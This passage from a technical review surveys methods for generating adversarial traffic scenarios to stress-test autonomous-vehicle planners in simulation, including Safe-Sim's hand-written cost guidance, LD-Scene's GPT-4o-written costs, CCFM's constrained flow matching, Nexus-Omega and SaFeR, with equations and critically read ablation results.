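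Strong guidance may also favour crashes that no planner could have avoided. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) finds that classifier guidance works by pushing samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions are uncertain, and that larger guidance scales increasingly distort the denoising path. If the classifier separates crashes from near misses, the scenarios on that boundary would be those in which a slightly better planner could have escaped, so strong guidance may steer the test away from them. AdvDiffuser's collision reward and DiffScene's collision bonus could both have this effect, because neither objective rewards scenarios that leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid the crash.

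## Steering a diffusion model with hand-written costs: Safe-Sim and its successors

A tester can also write the attacker's objective by hand, as a cost function based on something measurable, such as the distance between two cars. The gradient comes directly from this function, so the attack doesn't need a reward network or the thousands of example scenarios used to train one. *Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in an attack where every car replans while the planner under test reacts. Later systems changed how the tester writes and weighs the cost functions, and how quickly the traffic can replan.

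### How Safe-Sim produces half a second of traffic

Safe-Sim trains one diffusion model on nuScenes and uses it to drive every car except the ego vehicle. Twice per simulated second, it goes through the following cycle:

1. For each car, the model takes the surrounding map, the last second of nearby traffic and a sequence of random numbers. The numbers stand for the car's accelerations and turning rates over the next 3.2 seconds.
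2. The model predicts the clean sequence of actions directly, instead of estimating the noise. A simple vehicle model turns these actions into positions, speeds and headings.
3. Safe-Sim computes its costs on this clean trajectory and shifts the trajectory along the gradient that lowers them.
4. It combines the shifted trajectory with the current noisy one to get a slightly less noisy version, and returns to step 2. After 100 rounds, the trajectory is finished.
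5. Safe-Sim generates a batch of samples for each car (20 in the experiments) and keeps the one that best meets that car's costs.
6. All the cars follow the first half-second of their plans while the planner drives the ego vehicle. The cycle then starts again from their new positions.

Early in denoising, the noisy sample describes a car that moves erratically, so its distance from the ego vehicle means little. Chang and colleagues therefore apply the costs to the model's prediction of the clean trajectory, and report that this makes the generated trajectories smoother and more stable.

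Their vehicle model is a unicycle, which always moves in the direction it is facing. A car therefore can't slide sideways, but unlike in the bicycle model, it can turn on the spot, because its turning rate doesn't depend on its speed.

The attack also requires predicting what the planner will do next. Chang and colleagues predict the ego vehicle's path with the same diffusion model, as if an ordinary driver were at the wheel. If the planner brakes unexpectedly, the adversarial vehicle heads for the wrong place for up to half a second before it can correct its course.

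### The five costs

Each car tries to make the following total as small as possible:

$$J = \rho\,(J_{coll} + J_{v} + J_{ttc}) + J_{route} + J_{Gauss}$$

The three terms in brackets make a car dangerous, and the other two keep it on its route and away from other cars. The distance and relative-speed costs are

$$J_{coll} = \sum_t d(t), \qquad J_v = \sum_t \big|v^{ego}_t - v^{adv}_t - v_{diff}\big|\;\mathbf 1[d(t) < d_{col}]$$

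where $d(t)$ is the distance between the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle at time $t$. The second cost compares the difference between their speeds with a target $v_{diff}$ that the tester chooses. It applies only once the cars are closer than $d_{col}$, so it affects how hard they hit without dictating how the adversarial vehicle approaches.

The time-to-collision cost assumes that both cars will keep their current velocity:

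$$J_{ttc} = -\sum_t \exp\left(-\frac{\tilde t(t)^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{\tilde d(t)^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$$

Here $\tilde t$ is the time until the cars would be closest and $\tilde d$ is how far apart they would then be. The constants $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set how quickly the cost fades as the time and distance grow.

Suppose the car from the cut-in example, 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, is still in the next lane, 3.7 metres to the side. If both cars drive straight on, they will be closest in two seconds, 3.7 metres apart. If the other car drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 1.85 metres per second, the predicted gap falls to zero. This cost therefore rewards the drift while the cars are still more than 10 metres apart.

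The remaining two costs are

$$J_{route} = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; |d_n(t)| - d_m\big), \qquad J_{Gauss} = \sum_t \sum_{i,j} \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\, d_{t}^{ij}(t)^2 + d_{n}^{ij}(t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The route cost applies when a car's sideways distance $d_n$ from its planned route exceeds a margin $d_m$. The Gaussian cost discourages collisions among the cars that Safe-Sim controls. It measures the gap between cars $i$ and $j$ separately along the direction of travel ($d_t^{ij}$) and across it ($d_n^{ij}$). When $\lambda$ is below 1, the cost is higher for a car close ahead than for one equally close in the next lane, where cars routinely pass each other.

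Two of these formulas differ from the printed versions, which seem to contain errors. Chang and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the distance sum, so lowering the cost would drive the attacker away. Their route formula uses $|d_n - d_m|$, which penalises a car for driving exactly along its route. Their software presumably does what they intended, since the attack works. Anyone who knows what the formulas are for can find such errors by reading them, which isn't possible with a trained reward network.

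### One weight makes a car adversarial

All the cars use the same diffusion model. A car with $\rho = 0$ ignores the three dangerous terms and drives normally, while a car with $\rho = 1$ tries to hit the ego vehicle. The tester can pick one car in or near the ego vehicle's lane and fix its weight at 1 for the whole simulation, or let the weights change according to distance:

$$\rho_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

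where $d_i$ is the distance in metres between car $i$ and the ego vehicle. With one car 8 metres away and another 10 metres away, the nearer gets a weight of 0.88 and the farther 0.12. This usually prevents everyone from attacking at once.

But the weights always add up to 1, so some car becomes the attacker even if none is in a position to threaten the ego vehicle. The formula also doesn't account for direction, so unlike Strive, it can select a car behind the ego vehicle.

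### Starting from a proposed collision

The costs reward a crash but don't specify its type. To influence the type, Safe-Sim uses partial diffusion, which starts from a rough collision path instead of pure noise.

Simple rules produce the path. They find where the lane centrelines of the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle cross, and choose an acceleration that brings the adversarial vehicle to that point early, on time or late. They can also move the path up to 2 metres to either side of the centreline. Changing the timing and the lane can turn a front collision into a side or rear one. Safe-Sim then adds noise to the proposed path $\tau_0$:

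$$\tau_{k_p} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k_p}}\;\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{k_p}}\;\epsilon, \qquad k_p = \gamma K$$

$K$ is the total number of denoising steps and $\gamma$ is a ratio between 0 and 1. With $K = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, Safe-Sim adds 20 steps of noise and then removes it in 20 guided steps. The denoising should make the path look more like real driving while keeping its general shape. Safe-Sim generates a new proposal each time it replans, because the ego vehicle may have slowed down or turned.

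Chang and colleagues varied the ratio to see how much of the proposal is kept. The last column gives the typical difference from the proposed path during the first second, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

| Ratio $\gamma$ | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Difference from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no denoising) | 26.8% | 17.5 | 1.8 m |
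| 0.2 | 14.6% | 2.3 | 4.5 m |
| 0.4 | 17.1% | 2.3 | 4.4 m |
| 0.6 | 9.8% | 2.0 | 4.1 m |
| 0.8 | 12.2% | 2.4 | 4.7 m |
| 1.0 | 14.6% | 1.75 | 6.0 m |
| No proposal | 7.4% | 2.2 | 5.8 m |

Without denoising, the adversarial vehicle corners at nearly twice the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres can't manage. A ratio of 0.2 removes that problem but also prevents almost half of the collisions. Between 0.2 and 0.8, neither the collision rate nor the difference from the proposal follows a clear trend, so $\gamma$ works mostly as an on/off setting. The collision rates appear to be based on about 41 scenes, so a single crash would change them by 2.4 percentage points.

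A difference of more than 4 metres in the first second is wider than a lane. The proposal can still influence which way the adversarial vehicle approaches, but it is unlikely to control details such as a 2-metre offset.

### How much control the tester gets

In a test with the attacker chosen in advance, Chang and colleagues compared guidance alone with guidance plus partial diffusion. Adding partial diffusion raised the collision rate from 23.9 to 29.0 per cent. It more than tripled the variance in where the cars hit, from 1.62 to 5.44, and increased the variance in impact angle from 2.22 to 3.10. The variance in relative speed fell from 2.99 to 1.96.

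Partial diffusion therefore produces a wider range of impact points and angles from the same scene, which is useful for finding different faults. The wider range is weaker evidence that testers can choose the collision type, because the experiment didn't measure how often a request for a side collision led to one. The evidence for that choice comes from illustrated examples.

Controlling aggressiveness worked better. At intersections, Chang and colleagues raised the weight of the time-to-collision cost from 0 to 1 and then 2, and the collision rate rose from 48.2 to 53.6 and then 60.7 per cent. The realism measure, which compares accelerations and jerk with recorded driving, worsened slightly from 0.76 to 0.81.

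The relative-speed cost had a much weaker effect. The supplement to *Safe-Sim* defines relative speed as the ego vehicle's speed minus the adversarial vehicle's. Raising the target from −2 to 2 metres per second raised the actual relative speed only from 0.90 to 1.94, about a quarter of the requested change. With a target of −2, the adversarial vehicle should have been faster than the ego vehicle, but on average it was slower. Chang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the planner, which can brake or swerve in response to the attack. Any closed-loop attack has this limit, because the tester controls only one of the two cars.

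### Adding costs and checking the result

Costs other than Safe-Sim's can also lead to crashes. In *Data-driven Diffusion Models for Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Simulations*, Lu, Azam and colleagues (2024) used an objective with no reward for hitting the ego vehicle. One term rewards changes of speed and direction, another brings the number of cars around the ego vehicle close to five, and a third keeps each car's average speed normal. Using all the terms to make traffic crowded and erratic raised the ego vehicle's collision rate from 23 per cent of scenarios without guidance to 64 per cent.

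Because guidance follows a formula literally, the reward for changing speed and direction frequently sent cars off the road when used alone. Lu and colleagues therefore always paired it with a cost for leaving the road.

A penalty like that only discourages leaving the road, and a large enough reward for danger can outweigh it. A 2025 version of guided latent diffusion steers the latent codes of a traffic model with adversarial costs, then filters the finished samples for physical feasibility, so no reward for danger can compensate for failing the check. The filter doesn't improve the samples, however, so if strong guidance makes nearly all of them infeasible, many denoising runs will produce few usable scenarios.

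### A language model that writes the costs

Writing cost functions takes some skill, and different maneuvers, such as a cut-in and a U-turn, need different formulas. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to write them. The tester describes the attack in ordinary language, for example by asking for an adversarial vehicle that overtakes the ego vehicle and then hits it at high speed.

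The language model first classifies the request as weak, medium or strong. Words such as "gentle" indicate a weak attack and words such as "aggressive" a strong one, and a request without clear signals counts as medium. The model then picks the cost weights from a range fixed for each class, 0 to 1 for weak, 1 to 10 for medium and 10 to 100 for strong. Finally, it writes the adversarial part of a code template that already contains penalties for leaving the road and for hitting bystanders.

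LD-Scene runs the code in a short closed-loop test. If the code fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. This catches code that crashes, but code that runs may still describe the wrong manoeuvre, so the tester has to read the code or watch the resulting scenarios to check.

The underlying traffic model combines Strive's trained encoders and decoder with a new diffusion model that generates the latent codes. Each guided step decodes the codes into trajectories, computes their costs and uses those costs to adjust the codes. The bystanders' costs change only the bystanders' codes, and the adversarial vehicle's costs change only its own.

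Without guidance, the adversarial vehicle hit the ego vehicle in 1.26 per cent of scenarios. The adversarial cost alone raised this to 39.68 per cent, and adding all the realism costs raised it to 40.75 per cent. The adversarial vehicle left the road in 12.52 per cent of cases under full guidance and 11.44 per cent without guidance, so most of its off-road driving comes from the traffic model or how LD-Scene measures it.

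The attack level had a less regular effect. Weak attacks caused collisions in 30.63 per cent of scenarios, medium ones in 40.75 and strong ones in 39.33. Peng and colleagues suggest that a fast overtaking manoeuvre is easy to mistime. Their three requests also described different manoeuvres, such as a low-speed collision for the weak attack and a high-speed overtake for the strong one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

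### One model as planner and attacker

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on nuPlan and uses it both to plan for the ego vehicle and to drive the adversarial vehicle. The two roles share a scene encoder but generate their trajectories separately. The other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model, the car-following formula that RouteGAN was tested against.

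Some of their costs describe a manoeuvre and don't mention a collision:

$$E_{cut} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \delta(k)^2, \qquad E_{brake} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k \max\big(s(k) - s^*(k),\, 0\big)^2$$

The first cost falls as the adversarial vehicle nears the centre of the ego vehicle's lane, where $\delta(k)$ is its sideways distance from that centre at step $k$ of a $T$-step plan. The second applies when the distance the adversarial vehicle has travelled, $s(k)$, exceeds the target $s^*(k)$. Gradually lowering the target speed makes the vehicle brake smoothly. A tester can chain the two costs, for instance to make the vehicle brake to close the gap and then cut in.

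For intersections, Pal and colleagues modify the time-to-collision cost to compare the adversarial vehicle's current position with the ego vehicle's predicted position a little later. Aiming at the ego vehicle's current position tends to produce abrupt crashes that leave the planner no time to react. With a lead of half a second and an ego vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, the adversarial vehicle would aim 7.5 metres further along the ego vehicle's path.

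The paper tests two planners on 25 scenes with an attack that combines a cut-in with braking. One is Diffusion Planner, an existing design, and the other is SSDS-DP, the paper's own modification of it.

| | Diffusion Planner, no attack | Diffusion Planner, attacked | SSDS-DP, no attack | SSDS-DP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan driving score | 80.49 | 67.29 | 84.65 | 53.96 |
| Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault | 4% | 23% | 4% | 26% |
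| Acceptable time to collision | 91% | 87% | 96% | 70% |
| Comfortable driving | 70% | 61% | 83% | 78% |

The attack lowered the driving score of SSDS-DP by 30.7 points and that of Diffusion Planner by 13.2. In both cut-in and braking scenes, the planners only braked and never steered to avoid the adversarial vehicle.

Pal and colleagues conclude that a planner that does better on standard tests can be less robust. The evidence for this is limited. SSDS-DP was ahead on these 25 scenes before the attack, but it had already scored lower than Diffusion Planner in nuPlan's hard test scenes with reactive traffic (65.93 against 69.26). The difference in at-fault collisions is less than one scene. Pal and colleagues also chose the scenes by hand, using criteria fixed beforehand, and say they can't fully rule out selection bias.

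### Faster replanning and a dial for aggressiveness

Denoising takes time, and a closed-loop attack has to repeat it at every replanning step. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) shortens it by starting closer to the final result. A separate network predicts six possible futures for each car. The method compresses these into short codes and starts denoising from random codes with the same average and spread. These proposals represent ordinary driving and mainly save time, unlike Safe-Sim's, which are collision paths that influence the type of crash.

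On an H100 graphics processor, five denoising steps took 91 milliseconds without guidance and 129 with it. At 25 steps, the times were 411 and 526 milliseconds. The traffic replans ten times per simulated second, so even with five steps, guided simulation takes about 1.3 seconds per simulated second. The guidance in these measurements keeps cars on the road and apart from each other. An attack that makes several rounds of changes at each step would probably take longer.

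The extra denoising steps didn't improve the traffic either. With guidance, going from 5 to 25 steps raised the collision rate among all cars from 4.02 to 4.69 per cent and worsened the realism measure from 0.51 to 0.69. Peng and colleagues also found that more steps made LD-Scene's scenarios less realistic and less effective. They suggest that errors accumulate.

For attacks, Phoolari and colleagues treat the scene as a chase. Guidance alternates between moving the adversarial vehicle towards the ego vehicle and moving a predicted ego vehicle out of its way. They tested three settings on 100 scenarios:

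| Pursuit weight | Step size | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Adversarial vehicle off the road | Realism measure (lower is better) | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.21 m/s |
| 30 | 0.07 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.05 m/s |
| 60 | 0.10 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.82 m/s |

This control is much more predictable than LD-Scene's levels or Safe-Sim's noise ratio. Each higher setting increases collisions and impact speed and makes realism worse. Because the pursuit weight and the step size increase together, readers can't tell from the table which of them matters more.

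### Written costs or a learned reward

With a hand-written cost, the tester can see exactly what counts as danger and change it without retraining the diffusion model. If Safe-Sim's adversarial vehicle keeps hitting bystanders, the tester can raise the weight of the Gaussian cost and run the scene again.

Peng and colleagues point out that hand-written cost functions require expertise, and that a learned reward must be retrained for each kind of attack. LD-Scene reduces the need to write code, but someone still had to choose the ranges for its weights. Pal and colleagues developed a more accurate form of guidance for their planner but used a simpler approximation for the attack, because the more accurate method has more settings to tune.

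Hand-written costs can also miss failures that nobody thought of. The distance between two cars is calculated the same way whichever planner drives the ego vehicle, so a cost based on it doesn't reflect a particular planner's weaknesses, such as misjudging crossing traffic. It exposes that weakness only if the adversarial vehicle happens to approach from the side. A reward learned from past crashes could capture the weakness if the training data includes enough of them. Written costs are therefore better for testing a manoeuvre that the tester can already describe, while learned rewards have more to offer in a search for unknown faults.

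### Costs that work against each other

Adding a cost function can weaken an attack in ways that are hard to predict. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, 54 per cent of scenarios led to collisions with the traffic-density cost alone and 38 per cent with the average-speed cost alone, but only 31 per cent did with both.

Safe-Sim's results also depend on how the attacker is chosen, so cost weights tuned for one method may not suit another. When the attacker was chosen in advance, removing both the route cost and the Gaussian cost raised collisions from 23.9 to 53.5 per cent, although the adversarial vehicle also left the road more often (23.1 per cent, up from 13.8). When the attacker was chosen by distance, removing the Gaussian cost alone lowered collisions from 43.2 to 25.0 per cent.

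*CCDiff* (2025) measures such conflicts directly. In CTG, an earlier guided traffic model whose architecture Safe-Sim follows, the gradients of different costs conflicted for 9.1 per cent of cars. CCDiff reduced this to 4.8 per cent by identifying which cars are likely to affect one another and guiding only the most important ones.

The problem is worse when guidance also generates the ego vehicle's path. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cost for the ego vehicle's safety can then push the attacker away and cancel the attack. In another example, the attacker was meant to cut in tightly without a collision, but it pursues an ego vehicle that is already reacting, cuts in and brakes to a standstill. The paper's method avoids this by specifying which car each requirement may move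 and by planning the attack before the response. LD-Scene similarly updates the adversarial vehicle and the bystanders separately. Safe-Sim avoids the cancelled attack because the planner, not the guidance, drives the ego vehicle.

### Choosing the wrong car

The nearest car isn't always the most dangerous one. A car alongside the ego vehicle in a parallel lane may pose no threat, while one approaching a junction from the side could reach the ego vehicle in three seconds. *CCDiff* compares selecting cars by distance with selecting them partly by time to collision. When guidance could control five cars, selection by distance produced collisions in 37 per cent of scenarios, and including time to collision raised this to 46 per cent.

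Altering the wrong car can also make the crash less believable. In a scene with three cars in a line, the natural accident is that the middle car brakes suddenly and the rear car hits it. CTG instead accelerated the rear car into a middle car that hadn't braked. *CounterScene* (2026) looks for the one car whose behaviour keeps the scene safe and changes only that car, while the others continue to drive as the traffic model predicts.

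Even with a fixed attacker, the ego vehicle may crash into another car. Chang and colleagues tested five planners at intersections, and four of them hit other cars more often than they hit the adversarial vehicle. PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge, hit the adversarial vehicle in 26.9 per cent of scenarios and other cars in 50.7 per cent. Some of those crashes may have happened because the planner was avoiding the attacker, but they could also reflect ordinary faults in the simulated traffic. Without figures for the same scenes with no attack, we can't tell how many had each cause. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial vehicle sometimes hits a bystander before it reaches the ego vehicle, and that some collisions aren't the planner's fault.

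### Jitter from repeated replanning

A traffic model that plans the whole scene at once can't react when the ego vehicle does something unexpected. *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* (2025) describes the usual remedy of generating the scene again after each simulation step. But each new plan starts from fresh noise, so a car may begin to pass on the left and a moment later the model may generate a plan that passes on the right. The car can then make a series of abrupt corrections even if each plan is smooth.

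In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a motion-prediction model's realism score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times per second instead of twice. The model wasn't a diffusion model and produced the same output on every run of a scene, so new random noise in each plan can't explain the whole drop. Small errors also accumulate from one plan to the next.

Replanning less often also has disadvantages. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) finds that traffic models generally react better to the ego vehicle when they replan more than once per second, although for some models the accumulated errors outweigh the benefit. In *SceneDiffuser++* (2025), a diffusion model for simulating traffic across a city, frequent replanning gave more realistic collision rates and speeds, but the model was better at timing when cars enter and leave the scene when it replanned less often.

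The replanning interval can also determine whether an attack works. In one of CCDiff's examples, CTG caused a collision with oncoming traffic when it replanned every second, but not at any of the longer intervals tested, up to five seconds.

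## Constraints, resampling and reverse generation as alternatives to guidance

Guidance makes a crash more likely but does not guarantee one, and its gradient does not rule out impossible manoeuvres. With guidance alone, Safe-Sim's attacker missed the ego vehicle in about three quarters of scenes. Newer methods try to give the tester more control. Some correct the trajectory during generation until it meets stated conditions for a collision, or limit how far each denoising step can move it. Others choose only from moves that a traffic model rates as likely, or start from the collision and generate the approach backwards.

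### Flow matching with collision conditions

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, make the most direct attempt to require a collision. Their method uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that also turns random noise into a trajectory. Training pairs each recorded sequence of accelerations and turning rates $a_1$ with a sample of pure noise $a_0$, and draws a straight line between them:

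$$a(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a_0 + \lambda\,a_1, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A network $v_\theta$ sees a point on the line and the car's surroundings $c$, and learns to predict the direction $a_1 - a_0$. Many lines pass near any given point, so it learns their average direction. To generate new driving, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predictions in small steps:

$$a(\lambda + \Delta\lambda) = a(\lambda) + \Delta\lambda\; v_\theta(\lambda, a(\lambda), c)$$

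Here all the randomness is in the starting point, whereas the diffusion samplers described earlier add new noise as they go. CCFM takes 20 steps, compared with Safe-Sim's 100.

*Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (2025) introduced a way to impose strict conditions on this process for problems in physics, and CCFM adapts it to traffic. Twice per simulated second, it goes through these steps:

1. A selector pairs every nearby car with four collision types (rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on). It scores each pair on distance, relative position and heading, and road layout, and picks the highest score.
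2. CCFM estimates from the two cars' current velocities when they would be closest, and sets the impact between 0.5 and 1 second ahead.
3. Starting from noise, it takes one flow step towards realistic driving.
4. It works out where the resulting actions would put the adversarial vehicle at the moment of impact, and measures three errors: the distance between the intended contact points, any heading outside the range for that collision type, and any shortfall in closing speed. It then corrects the actions to reduce these errors, an operation called projection.
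5. It mixes the corrected actions with the original noise in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and returns to step 3. By the last round, no noise is left.

The correction in step 4 is

$$a \leftarrow a - 0.8\, J^\top (JJ^\top + \gamma I)^{-1} h$$

where $h$ contains the three errors, $J$ describes how each error changes with each action, and the small number $\gamma$ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the adversarial vehicle is going to miss by 2 metres. Guidance would shift its path by an amount that depends on the tester's chosen scale, whether or not that closes the gap. Projection estimates the smallest change to the actions that would close it and applies 80 per cent of that change, which leaves about 0.4 metres for the next round.

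Li and colleagues' algorithm makes only one partial correction per round and then clips the actions to permitted accelerations and turning rates, which can undo part of the correction. It therefore does not guarantee precise control of the collision, as they claim it does. CCFM enforces those limits exactly. The collision conditions also depend on the ego vehicle's expected path, and the planner can brake before the vehicle reaches the expected collision point. On nuScenes, 46.4 per cent of scenes ended in a collision with the adversarial vehicle.

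### What the CCFM ablations show

Without any attack, the flow model caused collisions in 8.2 per cent of scenes. Adding guidance in the style of Safe-Sim raised this to 10.2 per cent, while projection raised it to 46.4 per cent. The 10.2 per cent figure probably understates how well guidance can work, because the complete Safe-Sim reached 25.8 per cent in the same paper. Projection also left the realism measure almost unchanged (0.78 against 0.77 without an attack, where lower is better). But this measure covers only the vehicles that aren't attacking, so it provides little evidence about the attacking vehicle, whose realism is most in doubt.

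Most of the effect comes from the contact condition. On its own, it caused collisions in 51.6 per cent of scenes, and 82.1 per cent of those collisions were of the intended type. Adding the heading and speed conditions lowered the collision rate to 46.4 per cent and raised the share of the intended type only to 84.3 per cent.

The 84.3 per cent match may not hold for a tester who wants a particular type of collision. When Li and colleagues fixed the type in advance for every scene, the match fell to 70.7 per cent for rear-end collisions, 16.4 for head-on, 14.5 for side and 4.6 for cut-in. The higher figure depends on a selector that can change its choice of type every half second, so it partly measures how well the selector recognises a collision that is already developing.

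Often no feasible action satisfies the conditions. Even in scenarios that ended in a collision, the contact condition was physically unreachable 72.9 per cent of the time for side collisions and 28.8 per cent for rear-end ones. The short deadline may be one reason. In the cut-in example, a 10-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second leaves two seconds until contact, but CCFM would aim for contact within one. The adversarial vehicle would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, about the limit for ordinary tyres. CCFM replans until a feasible target appears, and if none does, the scene ends without a crash.

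The crashes can also be repetitive. Half of CCFM's collisions were rear-end hits on the ego vehicle, which Strive excludes because the planner can do little about them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

Work on flow matching outside traffic gives another reason for caution. Liang (2025), in *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation*, points out that the conditions describe finished samples, so imposing them on half-noisy ones can disrupt what the model has learned. *HardFlow* (2025) adds that early projection can rule out better solutions before the sampler reaches them. CCFM's mixing step limits the damage, since the first correction contributes only 5 per cent of the next sample. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, include the projection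 in training, so that the network learns from corrected samples. *MintFlow* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and looks for the smallest change, made at a single intermediate step, that leads to a valid result.

### An optimisation problem inside each denoising step

Nexus-Omega limits the size of each correction. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, which introduced it in December 2025, starts with Nexus, a diffusion model trained on more than 1,200 hours of nuPlan driving, and doesn't retrain it. At each denoising step, Nexus estimates the finished scene $\tilde x$. An optimiser then looks for a better scene $x$ close to that estimate:

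$$\max_x \; R(x) - \frac{A^2}{2\sigma^2}\|x-\tilde x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-\tilde x\| \le \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\sigma}{|A|}$$

$R$ rewards smooth driving and penalises vehicles for breaking the bicycle model, leaving the road or coming too close to one another. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in that step, and $A$ is the weight of the estimate in the next sample. With $\kappa$ set to 0.2, the mean of a step can move by at most 0.63 standard deviations, whereas a strong gradient moved it by five in the earlier guidance example.

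The method strictly enforces only this cap. The rules about roads and vehicle motion are penalties, so the optimiser can still break one if the alternatives score worse. The paper avoids strict projection because it could conflict with the cap.

Its ablations support that choice. A scene counts as valid if no vehicle collides, leaves the road or moves in a physically infeasible way. Nexus alone produced 32.4 per cent valid scenes, and Nexus-Omega produced 72.3 per cent. Without the cap, the figure fell to 18.2 per cent. A projection-style method reached only 26.1 per cent. It reduced the share of scenes with a vehicle off the road from 40.1 to 11.6 per cent, but the share of physically feasible scenes dropped from 88.6 to 50.3 per cent. Moving a car back onto the road at one moment can leave it with an impossible jump to its next position. CCFM is less prone to this problem because it corrects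 accelerations and turning rates instead of positions.

To create an attack, Nexus-Omega alternates between two optimisations. One finds a natural path for the ego vehicle that avoids the attacker, and the other finds a natural path for the attacker that makes the ego vehicle's best option worse. The extra push on the attacker is proportional to

$$\alpha\,\mu\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x^a}$$

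where $x^a$ is the attacker's path, $\alpha$ sets its aggressiveness, $\gamma$ measures how close the ego vehicle is to violating its safe distance, and $\mu$ is the price that keeping this distance adds to the ego vehicle's plan. If the ego vehicle has plenty of room, $\mu$ is zero and the push disappears. The method therefore starts the attacker on a route that is likely to cross the ego vehicle's path. It also applies the distance rule only where the ego vehicle would be responsible for a collision, which discourages attacks from behind.

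The paper compares this attack with three other ways of making Nexus adversarial:

| Source of the scenes | Scenes with a vehicle off the road | Physically feasible scenes | Scenes with a collision that wasn't the ego vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.0% | 81.2% | 1.0% |
| Nexus retrained on adversarial scenarios | 39.8% | 87.1% | 9.9% |
| Nexus with a goal point for the attacker | 45.1% | 45.2% | 11.0% |
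| Nexus guided by a distance cost | 26.8% | 85.6% | 7.1% |
| Nexus-Omega | 15.8% | 89.0% | 5.4% |

Nexus-Omega scores best of the four attacks in every column, but a vehicle still leaves the road in about one scene in six. Its feasibility figure is higher than that of recorded traffic, probably because noise in the recordings makes some real driving fail the check. The higher figure can't mean that its driving is more realistic.

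The evidence that Nexus-Omega's crashes expose faults in a planner is weaker. The rate of at-fault collisions by the ego vehicle rose from 0.02 to 19.5 per cent when it replayed its recorded path, and from 8.0 to 17.25 per cent when it kept a constant velocity. Fault was assigned under nuPlan's rules, but neither ego vehicle can react, so the crashes don't reveal a bad decision. Nexus-Omega also needs about five seconds to optimise an eight-second scene, and the paper leaves its use in closed-loop simulation to future work.

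When Nexus-Omega fails, the vehicles usually look wrong. Parked cars can drift as small errors add up, and cars may leave the road where map data is missing. If Nexus generates a very unrealistic path, the capped corrections may be too small to fix it.

### Choosing from a list of likely moves

An attack of this kind doesn't need diffusion or a gradient. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates traffic by predicting one token after another, much as a language model generates text. Each token combines an acceleration and a turning rate, with 63 levels of each, giving 3,969 possible tokens. A transformer trained on Waymo's recorded driving gives every token a probability, and a bicycle model turns the chosen one into motion.

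Every half second, SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely tokens for the adversarial vehicle. This list is its trust region, the set of moves that it treats as natural. From the list, it picks the token that brings the adversarial vehicle closest to the ego vehicle, as long as the ego vehicle still has a way out. To define a way out, Cui and colleagues use

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

where $s$ is the current situation and $\pi$ is a way of driving the ego vehicle. The function $h$ equals −1 while the two cars are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 otherwise. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks out the way of driving whose worst moment is least bad. If $V$ is zero or less, some way of driving avoids the collision.

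SaFeR then gives each token $w$ a loss and chooses the lowest:

$$L(w) = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } V \le 0 \\ V + 50 & \text{if } V > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the cars after the move. Suppose one token would leave them 4 metres apart with $V = 2$, and another 6 metres apart with $V = -0.5$. Their losses are 52 and 6, so SaFeR chooses the second, even though the first would bring the cars closer.

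SaFeR always chooses a move from the list of 20 tokens, but it can only estimate whether that move leaves a way to avoid a crash. Calculating $V$ exactly would require trying every way of driving, which is impossible, so Cui and colleagues trained a network to predict it from 300,000 simulated interactions. If the network rates all 20 tokens as leading to an unavoidable crash, SaFeR still has to choose one of them.

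In their ablation, without the escape condition, the adversarial vehicle hit a replayed ego vehicle in 82.7 per cent of scenarios, but a reacting planner solved only 52.7 per cent of them. Adding the condition lowered the collision rate slightly, to 76.1 per cent, and raised the share solved to 86.5 per cent. The planner in that test, Diffusion Planner, had also supplied some of the network's training data, so the network may have learned which situations this planner can escape, and a different planner might not escape them.

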